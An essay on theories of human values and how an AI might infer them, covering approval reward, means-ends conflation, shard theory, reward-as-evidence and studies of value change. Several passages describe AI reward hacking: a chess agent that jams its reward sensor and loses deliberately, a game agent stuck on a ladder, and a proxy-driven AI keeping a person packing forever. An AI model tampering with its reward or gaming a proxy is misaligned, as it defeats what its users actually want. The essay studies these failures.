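Most people expect their values to change as they get older, and many welcome this. That is surprising if people plan only to achieve their current goals. A woman who wants to cure cancer should then resist anything that might change her aims before a cure is found, because if she loses interest she will stop working on it.

Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* attributes the difference to an innate drive that he calls approval reward. When a man is with a friend, Zoe, and they are paying attention to each other, her pleasure makes him feel good and her displeasure makes him feel bad. The effect spreads to times when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day and explains much of pride, shame and rule-following. For example,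 a man who saves for three months to buy a car may not be delaying his reward, because he feels proud from the first week. Byrnes suggests that the drive depends on small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but those groups are hypothetical.

On this account, most higher-order preferences come from approval reward. People want to have the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read minds, because a person's own reward system responds to his thoughts. If the people he admires think well of someone who mellows with age, he will want to mellow, and approval reward will not push him to keep his current desires.

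The higher-order preferences that the previous section treated as authoritative may themselves be learned from other people. Masha's wish to stop sorting her lunches, for example, may have come from secular friends. Byrnes describes a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will think of reading as an addiction that keeps her indoors, and if they admire readers, she will blame her restlessness for taking her out. An AI that helped her overcome the "addiction" would be taking her friends' side. Masha's wish may still be a good one, since every wish has some origin, but she cannot use it as an independent check on what she has learned.

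Approval reward may explain too much, though. Byrnes says rebels seek approval from someone else, perhaps a film character. If imagined approval counts, it is hard to think of a motive that would refute the theory. Byrnes accepts that some higher-order preferences have other sources, but without a way to tell which ones do, an AI could not use the theory to sort Masha's preferences.

### Means mistaken for ends

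Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but she makes the same choice in both. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that an AI that even slightly confuses means with ends can produce the worst possible result.

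The proof uses a model with three states, which we can illustrate with holidays. An ordinary day has a reward of 0, a day of packing has a reward of −1, and a day at the sea has a reward of 100. A chance to go away comes up on one ordinary day in a hundred. If the woman takes it, she packs for a day, and then she can either pack for another day or leave. After one day at the sea she goes home. If she leaves whenever she can, each cycle lasts 102 days on average and has a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 a day.

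If we set the value of an ordinary day at 0, packing has a high value although its reward is negative. It costs 1 and leads to 100, and after subtracting the average earnings of the two days it takes, its value is about 97.1. Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from changes of scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. With β at 0.05, the AI's picture of the woman's goals is 95% correct:

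| Kind of day | True reward, r | Value, V | Proxy reward, r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Packing | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| At the sea | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The proxy reward for the sea is still far higher than for packing. But going to the sea means returning to a long wait, so under the proxy the full cycle earns about 1.02 a day, while packing every day earns 3.9. The AI therefore keeps her packing forever, at a true reward of −1 a day, the lowest of any policy. With these numbers, any β above about 0.02 has this effect. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that in their model, however small the minimum degree of conflation, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward once the final reward is large enough and chances to reach it are rare enough.

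A common way of learning rewards from human choices can completely conflate reward with value. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a robot on a grid has to reach a goal in one corner, the only place that carries a reward. People asked to compare two short paths will choose the one that moves towards the goal. The standard method assumes that they choose by the reward along each path, so it assigns reward to closeness itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on pairs of single steps from the same starting place, the method recovers the value function plus a constant. The reward for the shared starting place cancels out, leaving only the difference in value between the places where the steps end.

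Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to fit their definition only loosely. They expect trouble where the best states are hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that repeatedly has its patient resist handwashing for a minute, but never moves on to the longer periods that would cure him.

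This is the best reason to look beyond a person's present policy. In the reinforcement learning model of the brain, the reward signal and the value function are separate. An AI that knew only how much packing and the sea each attract the woman could easily confuse the two, but if it could also see which one produces a reward signal, it would know that she packs for the sake of the sea.

Two points weaken the argument. First, separating means from ends may not require a brain scan, because Van Roy describes another method, which assumes that people choose by reward and value together and estimates both from their choices. Second, the "true reward" in the proofs is defined as whatever the person ultimately cares about, which may not be the brain's reward signal. For example, Parfit's man who works for fifty years to save Venice has no innate reward signal for Venice. If reward signals determine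 his ends, he saves the city for the pleasure or admiration it brings him, which he would deny.

### Stimulated reward

If people ultimately value reward, the best life would seem to be one spent with an electrode stimulating the reward signal all day. Suppose an evening with friends has a settled value of 1 for a woman, her learning rate is 0.5, and an hour with the electrode would produce a reward of 10. She has never tried the electrode, so its learned value is 0 and she prefers her friends. After one session its value would be 5, and she would prefer the electrode. Before that session, an AI that served her present policy would not use the electrode, but one that maximised her reward signal would switch it on, and she would be grateful afterwards because of what she had learned.

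Hardly anyone thinks that the second AI would be serving her. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes explains why a person would refuse, using the example of a villain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon would not alter his own mind to mistake a paper circle on his ceiling for the moon, even though he would then feel that the moon was safe. He would judge the plan by his current value function, which favours the real moon.

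Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* separates the person who refuses the electrode from the system that would learn to accept it. He imagines a planner that pursues whatever it desires, and a demon that keeps adjusting those desires to match a reward function. Together they form a system that maximises reward, but the planner alone does not aim at reward. Whether the person would refuse the electrode therefore depends on whether we take the person to be the planner or the whole system. Most of us identify with the planner, whose desires at any moment are part of the present policy.

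Quintin Pope and Alex Turner reach a similar conclusion in their shard theory, which holds that reward shapes values without being what people value. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a 2022 summary by the research centre CHAI, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles. The person's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. The shard in this example favours seeing the friend, not reward as such, and a person who has never had an electrode has no shard that favours one.

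If this is right, it answers the objection by giving up much of the view that values lie in the process of learning. Reward and the learning rule explain how the woman came to love her friends, but she values the friends themselves, and an AI would find that value in the shards she has already formed.

Shard theory is disputed. *Shard theory is it true for humans* finds that it resembles known kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but neglects top-down influences. De Font-Reaulx's donut eater, who wants the donut less after reading its calorie count, has changed a desire by inference rather than by reward.

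Byrnes, too, calls the existing explanations of why people are not ruthless, including shard theory, wrong or unsatisfying. His example of a robot suggests why. The robot's owner presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice, but not to take pride in the rules themselves. Rewarding a child whenever a friend smiles might only teach him to make the friend smile, by lying if necessary. Byrnes thinks that sincere motives need a reward system that responds to a person's thoughts as well as to events. This disagreement is about how friendship forms, though, and on either account the electrode would be a poor substitute for friendship.

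One can also resist the electrode by treating reward as evidence of what is good for a person rather than as the good itself. This leads to a different view of values.

### Two upbringings

Suppose Masha has an identical twin who was adopted at birth by a secular family. The sisters begin with nearly the same θ(0) and the same U, and both enjoy approval. Masha's parents are pleased when she keeps meat and dairy apart, while her sister's are pleased when she tries whatever is served. After three equally warm responses, with a learning rate of 0.5, Masha's value for keeping the law and her sister's value for eating adventurously are both 0.875. An AI that knew only their shared learning rule could not tell which twin would want a cheeseburger.

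A defender of this view might hope that the difference is temporary. Under the temporal-difference rule at this learning rate, if two learners value something differently, the gap halves each time they both have the same experience of it. After ten such experiences, less than a thousandth of the gap remains, so innate reactions would eventually determine how much both learners value it.

But people choose many of their experiences. Masha, while devout, never eats the cheeseburger, so her estimate of it never changes. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for the same reason the man in the earlier example refuses heroin. Experience can also fail to correct a reaction. Someone who fears spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones and stay afraid, because the thought of a spider triggers alarm, and that alarm reinforces the fear.

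Upbringing may also affect the reward signals themselves. Byrnes believes that compassion depends on a learned detector of other people. The detector starts from innate responses to faces, voices and touch. It updates only when someone is actually present, but it also responds to people we are only thinking about. This would explain why most of us do not learn to betray absent friends, even when we could get away with it. But if the detector learns from the people a child grows up among, twins raised in different places might feel compassion for different creatures. An AI could not then treat innate reactions as a fixed standard shared by both twins.

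### Values learned from language

Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and machine learning, gives upbringing an even larger role. He holds that human values are mainly concepts people pick up from language and culture, and are only loosely connected to innate drives. Reward signals are strong and frequent when a person is hungry or in danger, but sparse in a comfortable life, where people fall back on asking what they should do. Their answer depends on what "should" means in their model of the world, which they built largely by learning to predict what others say.

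Millidge's account, which he calls speculative, challenges Byrnes's division between the two learning algorithms. On Byrnes's account, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda doesn't change a person's desires. Millidge thinks that learning which ideas go together can change them. If a man approves of one policy and keeps hearing it mentioned alongside another, the two ideas move closer together in his world-model, and some of his approval spreads to the second. This doesn't require a reward signal. It would explain why people's opinions on unrelated political questions are so often correlated, and Millidge believes that propaganda works this way.

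If he is right, an AI that read only the reward signals and U₂ would miss much of how Masha's values change. It would also need U₁ and everything she has read and heard.

Against this kind of view, Byrnes argues that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to. They copy people they admire, which is why a thirteen-year-old follows the fashions of seventeen-year-olds and ignores those of forty-year-olds. He adds that successful movements appeal to something innate, such as compassion, spite or a sense of justice, and that nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves.

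The leaves show that innate drives rule out some values but leave many others possible. People have formed movements to help strangers, partly out of compassion, and movements against them, partly out of spite. Byrnes accepts that both kinds of movement draw on real human drives, and that these drives may not fully determine which values people end up with. Innate drives can therefore explain why Masha cares about belonging, but only her culture explains why belonging meant keeping milk away from meat.

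### A rule and a history

The overview *Shard Theory* describes that research programme as an attempt to explain how a learner's values depend on its schedule of reinforcement, meaning which rewards it received, when, and for what. A learning rule U doesn't determine those values by itself. To recommend a lunch, the AI must also specify a starting state θ₀ and a history H, and then use V(x, U(θ₀, H)), which evaluates each option x by the values that U produces from that state and history.

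If H is the life Masha has actually led, the calculation gives her present parameters, and the AI will recommend what her present policy favours. It will also know how each of her wants arose. It might find that she avoids pork because of her parents' approval and oysters because one made her ill. But the rule and the history do not determine whether either origin should count against the want.

If H is instead the life ahead of her, the AI's actions will partly determine the answer. If H is a set of selected inputs, the target is a form of extrapolation.

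Instead of choosing, a defender could say that Masha's values are the whole function that maps each history she could have had to what she would then want. This has some appeal as a description of her temperament, because it includes how quickly she forgives and how much she needs company. But her twin and the Masha who never lost her faith have nearly the same function, so an AI that served only the function would have no reason to bring them different lunches, even if they wanted different ones.

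## The view that learning discovers values it does not create

People often describe a change in what they want as finding something out. A man who gives up law after a year will probably tell his friends that he thought he wanted to be a lawyer and then discovered he didn't. He is unlikely to say that the job changed his values. If he is right, learning gave him a better estimate of a latent value he already had. On this view, Masha and her twin could want different lunches and still value the same things, because at least one of them could be mistaken about what she values.

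### Reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a version of this view in 2024, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*. They distinguish learning from "learning about". A system learns if its behaviour adapts to its surroundings. It learns about something only if it has an internal representation of that thing and corrects it when evidence comes in. The mouse that responds to a sound needs only the first kind of learning. Wentworth and Lorell take people's remarks such as "I thought I wanted that" as a sign that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them.

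It is hard to see what could count as evidence for beliefs about values, since facts about how the world is do not settle how it should be. The role of reward signals is also uncertain. They clearly influence what people want, but hardly anyone thinks they are what people value. Wentworth and Lorell answer both questions by proposing that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about its own values.

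Their example is a man eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time. He enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells him they are ant larvae. He pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate. Someone else tells him they are very healthy, and he raises it again. This third change needs no new reward signal, because he already believes health is valuable. Finally, he recalls that he has an automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth, which would have produced the disgust whatever he valued, so he partly restores his original estimate.

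The last step is what statisticians call explaining away. Suppose the man starts with even odds that eating larvae goes against his values. If it does, he will feel disgust nine times in ten, and if it doesn't, one time in ten. Feeling disgust should then make him 90% sure that eating larvae goes against his values. Suppose he also has a reflex that independently produces disgust at insects nine times in ten. The chance of disgust becomes 99% if eating larvae goes against his values and 91% if it doesn't, so the feeling should raise his confidence only from 50% to about 52%.

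If people treat reward as evidence, telling them where a feeling came from should change how much they learn from it. Under the temporal-difference rule, a bad feeling lowers the estimate by the same amount whatever caused it, so telling them should make no difference.

### A signal that teaches and a goal that stays hidden

De Font-Reaulx reached a similar position, which he calls evidentialism about reward, starting from a puzzle in reinforcement learning. In the standard model, reward both corrects the learner's estimates and is what the learner tries to accumulate. In people, whatever corrects the estimates needs to be simple and innate, such as the signal from sweet food or pain, while whatever a person tries to accumulate needs to be something they could sensibly live for.

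If reward is the innate signal, science and love are only ways of getting more of it, and the best life is one with an electrode that triggers the signal. Some theorists instead identify reward with achieving goals that people acquire, such as seeing their children flourish. De Font-Reaulx objects that we then need to explain where the goals came from. The natural explanation is that people learned them, but learning needs a target, and on this view the target is the goals themselves.

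He proposes that the signal and the target are different. When we look at a tree, the light reaching the eye informs the brain about the tree's distance, but the brain represents the distance, not the light. Similarly, reward signals inform the brain about what he calls basic value.

Formally, let φ be a hidden parameter that fixes the basic value u_φ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes φ. It observes a signal o, and updates its belief b(φ) by Bayes' rule:

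b_new(φ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, φ) × b(φ)

The agent then estimates the value of a situation by averaging over the possible values of the parameter φ, weighted by how strongly it believes in each. The standard model is the special case in which the signal always equals basic value and the agent knows this. If the agent's model of the signal is correct and the evidence is not systematically misleading, its beliefs converge on the true parameter, φ*.

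Brains may not do Bayesian arithmetic, but de Font-Reaulx points out that they need not. The ordinary temporal-difference rule, with o in place of r, still arrives at the right values in simple settings if

E[o | s, a, s′, φ*] = u_φ*(s, a, s′)

The signal can be wrong on any occasion as long as it is right on average for each kind of step. Suppose a piece of cheese has a basic value of 1, but the mouse's signal is 0.6 on half of its meals and 1.4 on the other half. With a learning rate of 1/n, the mouse's estimate of the cheese's value still approaches 1.

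De Font-Reaulx also describes a case in which learning fails to discover basic value. Basic value depends on healthy eating, but the signal that learning relies on responds to sugar. If a cake has a basic value of −0.2 but always produces a signal of 0.8, the learned estimate of its value settles at 0.8, and eating more cake does not correct it.

A Bayesian learner could do better, but only if it already suspected that sugar distorts the signal. One hypothesis is that the cake is worth 0.8 and the signal is accurate. Another is that the cake is worth −0.2 and the signal overstates sweet things by 1. Both predict exactly the same signals from eating cake. A doctor could tell the eater that cake is bad for his health, but this helps only if he already has reason to think health matters more to him than sweetness. So the theory explains how an agent can learn its values from reward when it knows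 how the signal relates to them, but leaves open how anyone comes to know that relationship.

Commenting online as paul dfr, de Font-Reaulx concluded that an agent unsure whether its signal is accurate has a reason to avoid irreversible acts, since it might later find evidence that it was wrong about what it valued.

### An agent that could fool itself

If reward is only evidence of value, an electrode that produces reward seems to lose its appeal. De Font-Reaulx compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which we can disregard once we know its source. But Everitt and Hutter had already shown in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that treating reward as evidence is not enough to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward.

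They describe a chess program that is uncertain what to value. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program can choose to lose or to reach a neutral position, and it can also jam its reward sensor so that it always reads 1. If it loses with the sensor jammed, it will observe a reward of 1 for losing. Only the second hypothesis fits that observation, so the program will become certain that losing is worth 1. A neutral position would give it only 0, so it jams the sensor and loses on purpose to make itself believe that losing is good.

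Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow an action only if the probability that the program will see a given reward equals the probability, according to its beliefs about values, that the outcome deserves that reward. With the sensor jammed, the program is certain to see a 1, but it believes there is only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves a 1, so the rule forbids jamming it. Without the tampering, losing scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position.

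They prove that an agent restricted in this way ranks its actions by its current beliefs about values, so it gains nothing by corrupting the evidence. In a small simulation with 20 states and ten possible sets of values, an ordinary reinforcement learner always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at its maximum. Under most settings, the restricted agent was allowed to choose only states with an accurate sensor.

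The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. The designer also has to give the agent initial beliefs about values, and these beliefs must match the agent's reward forecasts whenever the sensor is accurate. Nothing prevents somebody else from jamming the sensor. There is also no reason to think human brains enforce the restriction. For example, a gambler who remembers his wins and forgets his losses is manipulating the evidence about whether he enjoys gambling.

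Everitt and Hutter's design also suggests why people welcome some changes in their values. An agent that pursued only its latest estimate of its values would resist learning, but theirs does not, because it tries to satisfy its values as it will later understand them. Byrnes explained people's tolerance of change by their wish for approval. If learning is discovery, a simpler explanation is that a woman who expects to mellow with age expects to become less mistaken about her values. She can still refuse Yudkowsky's pill, because it would change her opinion without giving her any evidence.

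### Telling a change of values from a change of belief

De Font-Reaulx holds that basic value never changes and that only estimates of it do. Wentworth and Lorell think values themselves sometimes change, so they need a way to tell a change in values from a change in estimates, and they offer one in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a strange computer-generated object, which they call a squirgle. The squirgle exists nowhere else, but a viewer can still learn about it, for example by noticing a scratch and predicting that it will be there later. They say the squirgle is real to the extent that we can describe the images more briefly as many pictures of one object. In the same way, a person has values to the extent that we can describe her reward signals more briefly as the output of one consistent valuation. The squirgle has changed if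 the screen shows one squirgle for an hour and a different one afterwards, but only the viewer's beliefs have changed if he notices a feathery patch that was in the earlier pictures too.

To find out whether someone's values have changed, we compare the lengths of two descriptions of her reward stream. Suppose it takes 200 bits to state a valuation and 10 bits to state the date of a switch. We then add the bits needed to record whatever the valuations fail to predict.

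| Description | Valuations | Switch date | Unexplained signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valuation | 200 | 0 | 700 | 900 |
| Two valuations, first case | 400 | 10 | 400 | 810 |
| Two valuations, second case | 400 | 10 | 550 | 960 |

In the first case, two valuations give a shorter description than one, so her values changed. In the second case, adding a second valuation makes the description longer, so if she now wants different things, only her beliefs about her values have changed. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who thinks he values power until he has a chance to get it by stepping on other people, and feels more squeamish than he expected. He would have felt squeamish at any earlier time, so one valuation covers his whole life.

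The test is less decisive than it looks because its result depends on how much data we have and how we write the description. It counts a change of values only if a second valuation saves more than 210 bits. If the second valuation saves one bit a day, the test will count a new mother's values as unchanged 100 days after the birth and as changed after 300, though only the amount of data has changed. If we state the second valuation as an amendment to the first, such as "as before, but the baby comes first", it might take 30 bits instead of 200. The total in the second case would then be 200 + 30 + 10 + 550 = 790, which is less than 900, so the test would count the same signals as a change of values.

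A commenter on the essay pointed out that rats find salt unpleasant at first but rewarding once they are deprived of it. It seems more sensible to say that the rats always valued keeping their bodies in balance than that their values reversed. Wentworth replied that the test gives the same answer, as long as a single valuation describes the rewards at least as briefly as separate ones do. It should, because a single valuation needs only one clause about the body's salt level to cover every reversal, while separate valuations need a new date for each. This matches the earlier treatment of Masha's hunger as part of her situation.

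Wentworth and Lorell count ageing and pregnancy as real changes of values, because the body sends different reward signals for a long time. But we could add a clause about age, just as we added one about salt. If someone likes novelty until forty and quiet afterwards, we can describe this as one valuation that depends on age or as two valuations, the second replacing the first at forty. For a single life, the two descriptions are about equally long. The test gives a clear answer for the rats because their salt levels rise and fall repeatedly. A person ages only once, so for ageing the choice is largely a matter of convention.

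Drugs are an even harder case. If half of a television screen turns blue, we conclude that the television is broken, because we know that televisions break in this way. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person who feels a drug rush should likewise conclude that something is interfering with his reward signals. The description "heroin adds 5 to the signal" is shorter than a whole new valuation, but "he values heroin at 5" is just as short and predicts the same signals, so we cannot use brevity to tell whether the signal is faulty or he values something new.

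### What long-run studies of values can show

In his 2025 exchange about the change-over-time model, Wentworth predicted that if learning mostly discovers values, "I thought I valued it but I didn't really" should be typical and "I used to value it but now I don't" should be unusual. He added that asking people would probably not settle the matter, because most of them do not carefully track the difference.

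Psychologists have measured how much people's stated values change, mostly with Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which sorts values into types such as security, power, benevolence (caring for people close to you) and self-direction. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They ranked the participants by how important each value was to them and compared the rankings over time. The correlation between rankings, which would be 1 if everyone kept their place, averaged 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years.

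Most of the shortfall from perfect stability in those figures was there after the first year. People are unlikely to change their values a lot in one year and then very little over the next eleven, so much of the shortfall is probably noise in how they answer questionnaires. If all of the first year's shortfall is noise, a rough correction puts stability over the twelve years at 0.44 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.83. Before correction, stability was lowest among Millennials, the youngest group, at 0.34, and highest among baby boomers, at 0.47.

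Rankings do not show changes that everyone goes through together. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, looked for these changes in two German panels. One followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, and the other drew on 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. All the values they measured changed up to the age of 40. As people got older, they cared more about others and about tradition and security, and less about status and success. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reviewed the field and counted only these two projects as taking a true lifespan approach.

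The discovery view can explain why the young change most. A learner who averages her evidence revises her estimate a lot after her tenth observation and very little after her thousandth. The view has more trouble explaining why people change in the same direction. If young adults were simply mistaken about fixed values, some should overrate success and others should underrate it. A shared drift suggests either that their values really change with age or that the young share a bias, perhaps from the culture around them. We cannot tell which from the questionnaires, because they record what people believe they value, and those beliefs would change in either case.

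Two further findings may support this view. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the values people considered more important were also more stable. People may have gathered the most evidence about the things they care about most, or they may simply hold on to their commitments. *Value incoherence precedes value change* reports that, in 13 samples totalling 7,126 children and adolescents, those whose values fitted together poorly at the start later changed their values more. Children may revise incoherent pictures of themselves as scientists revise incoherent theories, but careless answers would also produce both incoherence and apparent change.

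### Expecting to stay the same

People seem to underestimate how much their values will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, would change in the next ten, or both. At every age, people believed they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future.

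Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study compared predictions with memories. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap could appear even when their predictions are accurate. Later researchers compared predictions with measured change, but they disagree about the result. Harris and Busseri (2019) used three waves of an American survey of life satisfaction and concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) analysed the same data and concluded that people systematically expect too little. Both analyses concern life satisfaction, which is not a value. The illusion may also depend partly on culture. Young (2021), in *We think we've changed more in the past than we will change*, describes a cross-cultural study in which Americans seemed particularly prone to it.

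Caution is also needed for a statistical reason, especially if people are discovering their values. Suppose a woman rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 10 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7. Her best prediction is 5, although she is certain to move by 2 points. Any sensible learner is in this position, because if she expected her estimate to rise, she should raise it now. So people can predict no change on average while expecting a large change in an unknown direction. Quoidbach and colleagues also asked some people directly how much they would change, which avoids part of this problem if people take the question to be about the size of the change. But even a robust illusion would show only that people are too confident in their present values. They could be wrong because they will find out something about themselves or because they will become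 different.

### Does choosing something make people like it?

The same dispute has arisen over much smaller choices, where experiments are possible. In a design from 1956, people rate a set of items such as posters or music albums, choose between two that they rated equally, and then rate everything again. Usually the rating of the chosen item goes up and that of the rejected one goes down. For half a century psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

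In 2010 Chen and Risen argued that the pattern would appear even if preferences never changed. Izuma and Murayama explain why in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013). Suppose a woman's true liking is 6.6 for one poster and 7.4 for another. Her ratings are slightly noisy, so on the first day she gives both a 7. She is likely to choose the second poster because she likes it more. Her later ratings will average 6.6 and 7.4, so her preferences will seem to have moved 0.8 apart. Izuma and Murayama found this false effect when they simulated the experiment with fixed preferences. It was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, as the psychological theory also predicts.

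Chen and Risen in effect defended discovery against creation, because they held that the choice revealed an existing preference that the first rating had missed. To separate the two explanations, some researchers compared the usual procedure with one in which people chose only after both ratings, so the choice could not have influenced either. Another team used choices that could not reveal a preference. Participants believed they were choosing between two holiday destinations, but the screen had flashed only meaningless letters for two milliseconds. They later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had picked.

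Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in a review of earlier experiments. The latest meta-analysis, *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), covers 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. It found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no sign that selective publication explains it. However, for *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), Alós-Ferrer and Granic ran a large preregistered experiment in which people chose between lotteries for real money, and found no evidence that merely choosing an option makes it more attractive.

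The corrected effect seems to exist for ratings of everyday items, but it doesn't necessarily mean that choosing creates preferences. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, suggest that difficult choices make people think of things they had overlooked. Someone might rate a chocolate bar and an orange equally for taste, consider health only when he has to choose, and then rate the orange higher because he now has health in mind. A defender of the discovery view can say this person has learned more about how much he values the orange. Lee and Pezzulo, however, think their model fits better with the idea that people construct preferences while deliberating than with the idea that they retrieve finished ones.

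Lee and Pezzulo's explanation does not cover the holiday destinations, because the meaningless letters gave participants nothing to think about. A person might still treat her supposed choice as evidence that she liked the place, in which case she was misled. This reply protects the discovery view, but it could explain away almost any preference that an experimenter created.

A related finding weakens the older theory that people adjust their attitudes to justify what they have freely chosen. *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that in a large replication of a similar type of experiment, attitudes changed whether or not participants had acted freely. All of these experiments concern minor tastes and opinions over short periods. They show that even in controlled conditions it is hard to tell a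 better measurement of an existing preference from a new preference. It is harder still when comparing the devout Masha with the secular one, where almost nothing is controlled.

### Whether anything is there to discover

Learning about something usually requires that the thing exist. Wentworth and Lorell accept that values are fictional in the way that Harry Potter is. We see them only through reward signals, and no object elsewhere corresponds to them. They argue that we can still be right or wrong about values, because beliefs about them help to predict the signals. Similarly, in a simple model of a gas, someone who knew every particle's speed would still be slightly unsure of the temperature, but temperature is a useful quantity to estimate. They add that whether a person has such values is an empirical question. If no consistent valuation gives a short description of her reward signals,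 she has none.

De Font-Reaulx replies similarly to the charge that his theory requires objective values. He imagines Kurt, whose mind is organised around becoming holy. We can explain everything Kurt does by the amount of holiness he expects, even if nothing in the world is holy. Basic value is whatever quantity plays that role in a mind. Whether anything makes the mind's estimates of it accurate is a separate question.

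This is a fair defence of the theory as psychology. It helps less with value extraction, because an AI that serves Kurt has to know what would count as success. If nothing makes his estimates of holiness accurate, the AI cannot correct them and can only go by his present opinion. The same is true wherever the reward signals fit two valuations equally well.

Byrnes criticized the distinction between reliable and unreliable signals in a comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. He pointed out that some drug users say the drug is wonderful, not that it has hijacked their reward system. He thinks what they say depends on whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug. The woman whose friends admired walkers came to call her reading an addiction in much the same way. In another example, a man takes an allergy pill that makes him more and more tired. At first he blames the pill,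 but at some point he decides that he just wants to go to bed.

One reply to Byrnes was that the two accounts are compatible, because taking a drug can have a different value from being a person who takes drugs. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. The man who ate the escamoles dismissed his disgust as an automatic aversion to insects, yet his enjoyment of the taste was just as automatic. He could have trusted the disgust and dismissed the enjoyment as an automatic response to fat and salt. He chose which reaction to trust, perhaps because he wants to be an open-minded eater. If so, that preference determined what he counted as evidence about his preferences, and an AI that explained away the same reaction would be adopting that preference without having discovered it.

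Another commenter imagined a person who loses all reward signals and receives a device for programming new ones. He could restore his old excitement at solving problems or invent something different. It seems that he would still have values and would use them to decide which rewards to install, although on this theory rewards are supposed to be the evidence for values. The reply compared the brain to a messaging service whose main database has been wiped. The company can restore the messages from a temporary copy, but the database still normally holds the true record. The commenter pointed out that people also use their values to change their rewards in ordinary life, when there is no lost record to restore. For example, a man who values his health may train himself to enjoy running.

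Parents and friends also influence what a person finds rewarding. One commenter described a child whose playmates admire hard work and who comes to feel good about doing her duty. With different parents, she might have felt the same pleasure at solving puzzles. In either case she could later examine her reward signals honestly, but she would discover a different value.

The case of Masha and her twin raises the same problem. The short description "enjoys the approval of her family" fits both sisters' childhood reward signals, and the dietary law enters only as a fact about what pleased Masha's parents. On that description, Masha never valued the law itself, only the approval she believed she would get by keeping it. As a devout girl, she would have indignantly denied this. Suppose, however, that after years of approval, keeping the law came to feel good even when she was alone. The law would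 then belong in the description of her signals, and she would have been right about what she valued. But then her earlier learning, during her upbringing, created the value that her later learning discovered.

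## The view that values lie where reflection would end

If Masha's later learning can discover only what her earlier learning put there, it may be better to define her values as what she would value if she knew everything relevant and had finished thinking about it. On this view her present wants are provisional, and an AI should serve the values she would end up with. The AI would have to extrapolate those values, because no actual person ever finishes thinking about what they value.

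The AI would start with Masha's present parameters and run her learning rule on a series of improving experiences, towards a limit. It would need a way to decide which experiences improve a person and which of the resulting changes should count. It could supply good experiences and accept whatever her brain learns from them, or it could accept only the changes that meet her present standards for revising herself. Suppose that a month of watching slaughterhouse films every evening would stop her wanting meat. The first method implies that she does not value eating meat, while under the second the answer depends on whether she thinks such a month is a good way to decide.

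### Desires that survive the facts

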